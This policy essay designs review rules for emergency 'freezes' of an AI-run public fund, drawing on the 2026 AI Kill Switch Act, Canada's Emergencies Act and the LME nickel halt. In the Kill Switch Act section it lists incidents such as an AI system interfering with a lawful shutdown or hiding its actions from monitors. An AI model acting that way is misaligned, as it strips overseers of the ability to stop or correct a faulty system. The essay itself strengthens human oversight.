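Review matters most when a faction has four dependable votes on the seven-member council. The faction can then renew a freeze every day, and only someone outside the council can end it.

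### What makes a reviewer independent

A government that picks the reviewers after a freeze has begun can pick sympathetic ones. The fund therefore needs a standing panel. The legislature could elect three people by a two-thirds majority, so that the governing party needs opposition votes, and give them long, non-renewable terms so that they don't have to seek reappointment. A government could still punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the panel's budget, unless the law fixes that budget years ahead. A budget of 0.0001% of a $7 trillion fund would provide $7 million a year.

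The panel also needs its own copy of the evidence, including the data the AI fund manager received, the trades it made, the alarms the keyholders saw and the time each keyholder replied. The records should reach the panel automatically, because staff who select them could leave some out. The panel could also use a copy of the AI system to replay the hours before the freeze and see whether the fault recurs.

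Every citizen who receives the dividend has some stake in the ruling, but the rules can exclude anyone with a larger one, including keyholders, the AI system's supplier and its competitors, and investors who could profit from the ruling. A reviewer who hopes to become a minister has a stake too, so the rules should bar reviewers from government jobs for some years after they leave the panel.

### When to review, and what the panel may do

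Requiring approval before a freeze starts would be far too expensive. If the panel took three hours to decide, a real failure would cost the illustrative fund $6 billion in the meantime, as much as a needless six-day freeze. Requiring approval before a long renewal is much cheaper, because the AI fund manager is already switched off and each extra day of deliberation costs $1 billion.

The freeze should normally stay in force during the review. Suspending it would save money only if the chance of failure were below about 2%, and the panel won't know whether it is until it has reviewed the evidence. The panel therefore needs a short deadline, perhaps 48 hours, or an unjustified freeze will last its full term before anyone rules on it. The panel should also review every freeze automatically and be able to rule on one that has already expired.

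The panel should defer less to the keyholders' judgement the longer they have had to investigate. In the first hours, the panel should ask only whether a reasonable keyholder could have put the chance of failure above 2%. By the third day, the keyholders have had time to find evidence, and the panel can decide for itself whether that evidence justifies another renewal.

Letting the panel lift a freeze can end political abuse sooner, but the panel may also restart a broken AI fund manager. Suppose a faction with a dependable majority would keep the fund frozen for 14 days, and the panel rules after two. If the panel recognises and lifts 90% of such freezes, it saves an average of $10.8 billion per abusive freeze. If it also wrongly lifts 5% of justified freezes, and the broken manager then runs for a day, those mistakes cost an average of $2.4 billion per real failure. The power therefore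 saves more than it loses if there are more than about two of these long abusive freezes for every nine real failures. Where no faction has a dependable majority, daily expiry already ends most abusive freezes before the panel could rule. A sensible limit would bar the panel from lifting a freeze while a fault that engineers have documented remains unrepaired.

The panel might also take a key away from someone who abused it. This achieves little if the governing party can appoint an equally loyal replacement, so a different body should fill the seat for the rest of the term. A captured panel could use this power to expel the independent keyholders one by one, so a court should have to confirm each removal.

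Compensation is less useful here than in most disputes with a government, because a fund that compensates households for a late dividend pays them with their own money. It makes more sense for outsiders, such as a company that lost a sale because the fund could not complete it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US House of Representatives, shows how little protection a right of appeal can give. It would require large AI developers to be able to slow or shut down their systems, and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so.

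The secretary must first determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. This could be interference with a lawful shutdown, an AI system hiding its actions from monitors, or a loss of control. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The illustrative fund would lose that much in three minutes. The response must be proportionate to the incident.

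The secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but makes the decision alone. Requiring all three to sign would hardly help, because they all serve at the president's pleasure and so would still belong to one faction.

A company that objects has 48 hours to petition the same secretary for reconsideration, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that petitions at the deadline could therefore remain under the order for a week without getting a reply. A week's freeze would cost the illustrative fund $7 billion.

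The company can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. That court would be independent, but the bill sets no deadline for its ruling and gives no guidance on how far it should defer to the secretary. Congress receives a report on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require a vote. The order has no expiry date, so the system stays off if the secretary does nothing further and the court is slow.

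The bill is better on evidence, because it requires the company to preserve the model and its telemetry (the automatic record of what it did), which a court could later use to check the secretary's account. But after an order, the department that gave it conducts the compulsory audit, which examines only whether the company obeyed.

An AI-run public fund would probably fall outside the bill, because the bill covers companies that offer their systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The bill could easily cover the fund's supplier, though. An order to the supplier would stop the fund without any keyholder's signature, and only the company that received the order can appeal under the bill. To prevent the government from bypassing the quorum this way, a law creating such a fund would have to settle which procedure takes precedence.

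In the press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the sponsors argue that no current law requires developers to keep a working off switch, and that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They have a point. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of Rozenshtein's argument, describes enormous government power over advanced AI with no coherent legal framework for using it. The bill would at least define the incidents that justify an order and provide a route to court. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but supporting that requirement is different from supporting one secretary's power to use it.

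Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop a real cyberattack, and thinks it is much more likely to misuse the power. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*) that a mandated switch over an information technology would be extraordinarily dangerous if abused. He also fears that companies would only meet the government's standard instead of competing on safety. Writing on the wider push for such laws in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) find it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The bill is clear enough about who would order one. Its definition of a loss of control is vaguer, because it includes any system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, and a determined secretary could apply that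 very broadly.

Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January so that he would not have to reintroduce it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). His position is getting stronger, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and their party takes control of Congress in January. But President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

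### Canada's frozen bank accounts

Canada has much stronger review rules for emergencies, and they have been tested in practice. In early 2022, protesters against Covid-19 restrictions filled central Ottawa with trucks for about three weeks, while others blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government declared an emergency under the *Emergencies Act* (1988), which no government had used before. The government banned certain gatherings and told banks to freeze the accounts of people involved, without a court order.

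Under the act, such a declaration expires after 30 days unless the government renews it. The government must put its reasons before both Houses of Parliament within seven sitting days, and either House can end the emergency by voting against it. A House in recess must return within a week, which avoids the long gaps that Britain's rule on the Bank of England allows. Twenty members of the House of Commons or ten senators can force another vote later. The government must set up an inquiry within 60 days after the emergency ends, and the inquiry's report must reach Parliament within 360 days of that same date.

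The government revoked the declaration on 23 February, after nine days, while the Senate was still debating it. The reviews have taken far longer:

| Date | Reviewer | Result | Time since the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2022 | House of Commons | Confirmed it, 185 to 151 | 7 days |
| February 2023 | Public inquiry | Found the legal threshold met | 1 year |
| January 2024 | Federal Court | Found it unreasonable and unlawful | Almost 2 years |
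| 16 January 2026 | Federal Court of Appeal | Upheld that ruling | Almost 4 years |
| After May 2027 | Supreme Court | Not yet heard | More than 5 years |

Only Parliament could realistically have ended the emergency while it lasted. Its vote had some value as a check because the governing Liberals lacked a majority and needed another party's support. A government with a majority could have confirmed its own decision.

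The inquiry and the courts then disagreed. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the inquiry, concluded with some reluctance that the government had met the threshold, and accepted that reasonable people could think otherwise. The Federal Court of Appeal (*2026 FCA 6*, 2026) held that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed, or that existing laws could not resolve the situation. It accepted that the financial order had an important purpose but found its implementation "ad hoc and fraught with confusion". Banks had to disclose, without a warrant or a specific procedure, property they had "reason to believe" belonged to a designated person.

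The act lets the cabinet choose who leads the inquiry into its own decision, which makes a favourable finding easier to dismiss. This is a good reason for a fund to choose its panel in advance. The cabinet's choice of Rouleau doesn't mean he was biased, and the evidence was close enough that honest reviewers could disagree.

Getting a court to hear the case was difficult too. In April 2022 the government asked the Federal Court to strike out a challenge. In its brief, the Attorney General of Canada's *Mémoire sur la requête en radiation* (2022), it pointed out that the orders had ended and that the act already provided for a parliamentary committee and an inquiry. The Federal Court later dismissed some applications because the applicants lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the case. Two of the remaining litigants, Edward Cornell and Vincent Gircys, had had their accounts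 frozen, according to Western Standard's *Supreme Court to hear Carney government's Emergencies Act appeal*. Few citizens would have a large stake in a freeze of the fund, though almost all would have a small one, so automatic review is safer than waiting for a suitable plaintiff.

The Supreme Court agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal. Its docket, *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), lists filing deadlines into May 2027 but no hearing date. A nine-day freeze of the illustrative fund would cost $9 billion, and a ruling five years later would recover none of it. It can still restrain the next government, but the ministers who made the decision may have left office long before.

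### The London Metal Exchange's nickel halt

The London Metal Exchange (LME) halted nickel trading in March 2022, and critics mainly complained that it acted too late and then went too far. Tsingshan, a Chinese metals company, had made a huge bet that the price of nickel would fall. The price surged instead, leaving liabilities that threatened the whole exchange (Godell, 2023, *Everyone loses as London’s High Court rules for LME in nickel case*).

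The *Final Notice* (2025) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, gives an hour-by-hour account. On Monday 7 March the price rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to $50,300. Senior managers discussed a price cap and a halt but decided to wait. They then went off duty without telling the night team in Hong Kong to phone them if the price kept rising.

The price kept rising, and the exchange's automatic price limits began to reject trades. The night team believed its job was to let genuine trades through, so at about 4:49 a.m. London time it switched the limits off. The price went from $60,000 to $101,365 in 79 minutes. The team sent its usual email alerts, but nobody monitored those mailboxes at night. A board member woke at about 5:30 and saw the price on his phone. The managers were discussing it by 6:07 and stopped trading at 8:15.

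If the illustrative fund's keyholders took as long as the exchange did to act after one of them noticed a failure, the delay would cost $5.5 billion. The exchange's managers lacked a clear trigger, and the staff who were awake had no authority to stop trading and no training in when to wake someone who did. The managers did not have to persuade a rival faction.

Later that day the exchange cancelled every trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. Nickel trading resumed on 16 March. The fund's keyholders should not have the power to cancel trades, which is much stronger than the power to halt them because it takes away profits people have already earned.

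Traders who lost their profits accused the exchange of rescuing Tsingshan and its brokers at their expense. Cancelling the trades helped anyone who had bet on a lower price, which would count against the exchange if the decision were judged by who gained. But the exchange also had a reason that might have led a neutral body to cancel the trades. According to the FCA, collateral demands based on that morning's price would have come to about $20 billion and probably made several members default.

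Two investment firms, Elliott Associates and Jane Street, sued the exchange, but the High Court dismissed their claims on 29 November 2023, almost 21 months after the halt. *London Metal Exchange wins legal case against nickel trading suspension* (Gulliver-Needham, 2023) reports that the judges gave executives wide discretion over urgent decisions. The Court of Appeal agreed on 7 October 2024, citing a real risk of a "death spiral" in the metals market (Linklaters, *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*). The Supreme Court refused a further appeal on 29 January 2025. Three other groups of investors then dropped their claims, according to LME's *Judicial review*.

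The exchange's own review was faster. The exchange commissioned an outside review, promised beforehand to publish the results, and did so in January 2023, ten months after the halt. Two months later, it announced improvements based on the recommendations. A review is hardly independent when its subject commissions it, but the promise to publish made it harder for the exchange to hide damaging findings.

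The FCA announced its investigation in March 2023 and fined the exchange £9.2 million on 19 March 2025, three years after the halt. The FCA considered that quick, because the investigations it closed in 2023/24 had averaged 42 months. It criticised the exchange for inadequate controls, written policies and training, and for leaving junior staff to switch off the price limits without oversight. The lawsuits concerned the emergency measures of 8 March, which the judges found lawful. A fund that reviewed only its freezes would similarly miss the hours of inaction before them, when most of the damage may have occurred.

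The investigation also found that the exchange had no reliable log of its price limits and could not give the FCA accurate answers for several months. The exchange took more than two months to disclose that the limits had been off. The FCA does not suggest that this was deliberate, but a faction with something to hide could do the same on purpose. Sending the fund's logs straight to the panel would prevent this.

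### Does fear of review make keyholders hesitate?

Canada's government thinks strict review can make an emergency power useless. It told the Supreme Court that the lower courts had engaged in "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight", according to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026). Its opponents also expect review to deter politicians from using such a power, and they welcome that effect. Eyre, in *Trudeau’s ultimate overreach*, hopes that a final defeat would make politicians "think twice", though she doesn't expect anyone responsible to face sanctions.

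Hesitating to use Canada's Emergencies Act does less harm than hesitating to freeze the fund would. Parliament wrote the act narrowly because governments had abused the law it replaced, and no government used it for its first 34 years. The fund's keyholders may need to freeze it every year, often when the chance of failure is 2%.

The effect on them depends on how the panel judges. Suppose a keyholder dreads an adverse finding as much as the fund losing $10 billion. If the panel condemns every freeze that turns out to be unnecessary, the keyholder will sign only when

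p × 48 > 1 + (1 − p) × 10,

where p is the chance of failure and the amounts are in billions of dollars. That requires p to be above 19%, so the keyholder would ignore most of the alarms that deserve a freeze. If the panel instead judges by what the keyholder knew at the time, and wrongly condemns only 5% of honest but unnecessary freezes, the last term shrinks to (1 − p) × 0.5. The threshold is then about 3%, close to the ideal.

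Punishing missed failures as well does not correct for a panel that judges by hindsight. If a keyholder dreads blame for a missed failure as much as blame for a false freeze, the threshold for freezing falls only from 19% to 16%. Bringing it back to 2% would require blame for a missed failure to be 47 times as painful as blame for a false freeze. Telling the panel to ignore what came to light later is much easier.

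The nickel case suggests that legal protection doesn't guarantee quick action either. The LME has statutory immunity from most damages claims over its regulatory work, though not from those based on human rights, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024). Its managers still waited on 7 March. They may have feared for their reputations, which immunity does not protect, but the FCA gives a simpler explanation. The exchange's prevailing view was that trading should continue unless the market became disorderly, and it had not trained its front-line staff to recognise disorder. Written triggers and regular drills would probably do more than removing review to help the fund's keyholders act quickly.

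### Protecting honest mistakes

The Emergencies Act bars damages suits against ministers and public servants for what they do under it in good faith, but the state remains liable. Anyone who suffers a loss is entitled to reasonable compensation if they give up their right to sue, and can appeal to a federal judge if the minister offers too little. The LME's immunity protects the institution itself, so traders had to frame their damages claims as human rights cases.

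The Canadian arrangement suits the fund better. The fund's keyholders could not pay for a $1 billion mistake, so making them liable would mostly discourage careful people from serving. The fund should also pay their legal costs from the start, because five years in court would ruin even a keyholder who eventually won. A keyholder who took a bribe or falsified evidence should lose the protection and repay the costs.

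The test of good faith needs to be stricter than sincerity, because a faction could always claim to be sincere. The rules could require keyholders to have examined the evidence, recorded their reasons before the outcome was known, and declared any personal interest. A keyholder who signed because a minister asked them to would fail this test, even if the AI fund manager turned out to be faulty.

Keyholders who are merely careless or biased are harder to deal with, since nobody can prove bad faith. The panel could take away a key after a pattern of unreasonable votes, but it must allow for its own errors. Suppose it reviews each keyholder's vote on 20 alarms a year and wrongly calls 5% of an honest keyholder's votes unreasonable. If one adverse finding were enough for removal, an honest keyholder would have a 64% chance of losing the key within a year. If removal required four findings, that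 chance would fall to 1.6%, while someone who drew adverse findings on 30% of their votes would still lose the key 89% of the time. A faction that abused its power only twice, just before an election, would stay below the limit, so those two votes would need a separate investigation into bad faith.

### Reviewing a refusal to freeze

Courts mostly review what officials have done. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, gives nobody a right to challenge a secretary who leaves a dangerous system running. Canada's inquiry likewise begins only after a declared emergency ends, so a government that fails to declare one avoids that inquiry.

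In the illustrative fund, an unjustified refusal to freeze can cost $48 billion a day, so the panel should examine refusals at least as carefully as freezes. It could investigate every alarm that preceded a large loss and a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, the panel would tend to judge by hindsight and would never see the reckless refusals that happened to end well.

A single refusal is easier to defend than a shared pattern of refusals. If each honest keyholder has an independent 30% chance of not signing in time during a real failure, the governing party's three will all fail to sign only 2.7% of the time, and will do so in two consecutive failures about once in 1,400 cases. Shared evidence could make such coincidences more common, so the panel should check whether the other four keyholders saw the same data and signed.

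The panel should not be able to order a freeze when the keyholders refuse. It would be slower than the keyholders, and it could not then judge its own decision. If they refuse too often, the better remedy is to give the single key that starts a short freeze to someone more willing to use it.
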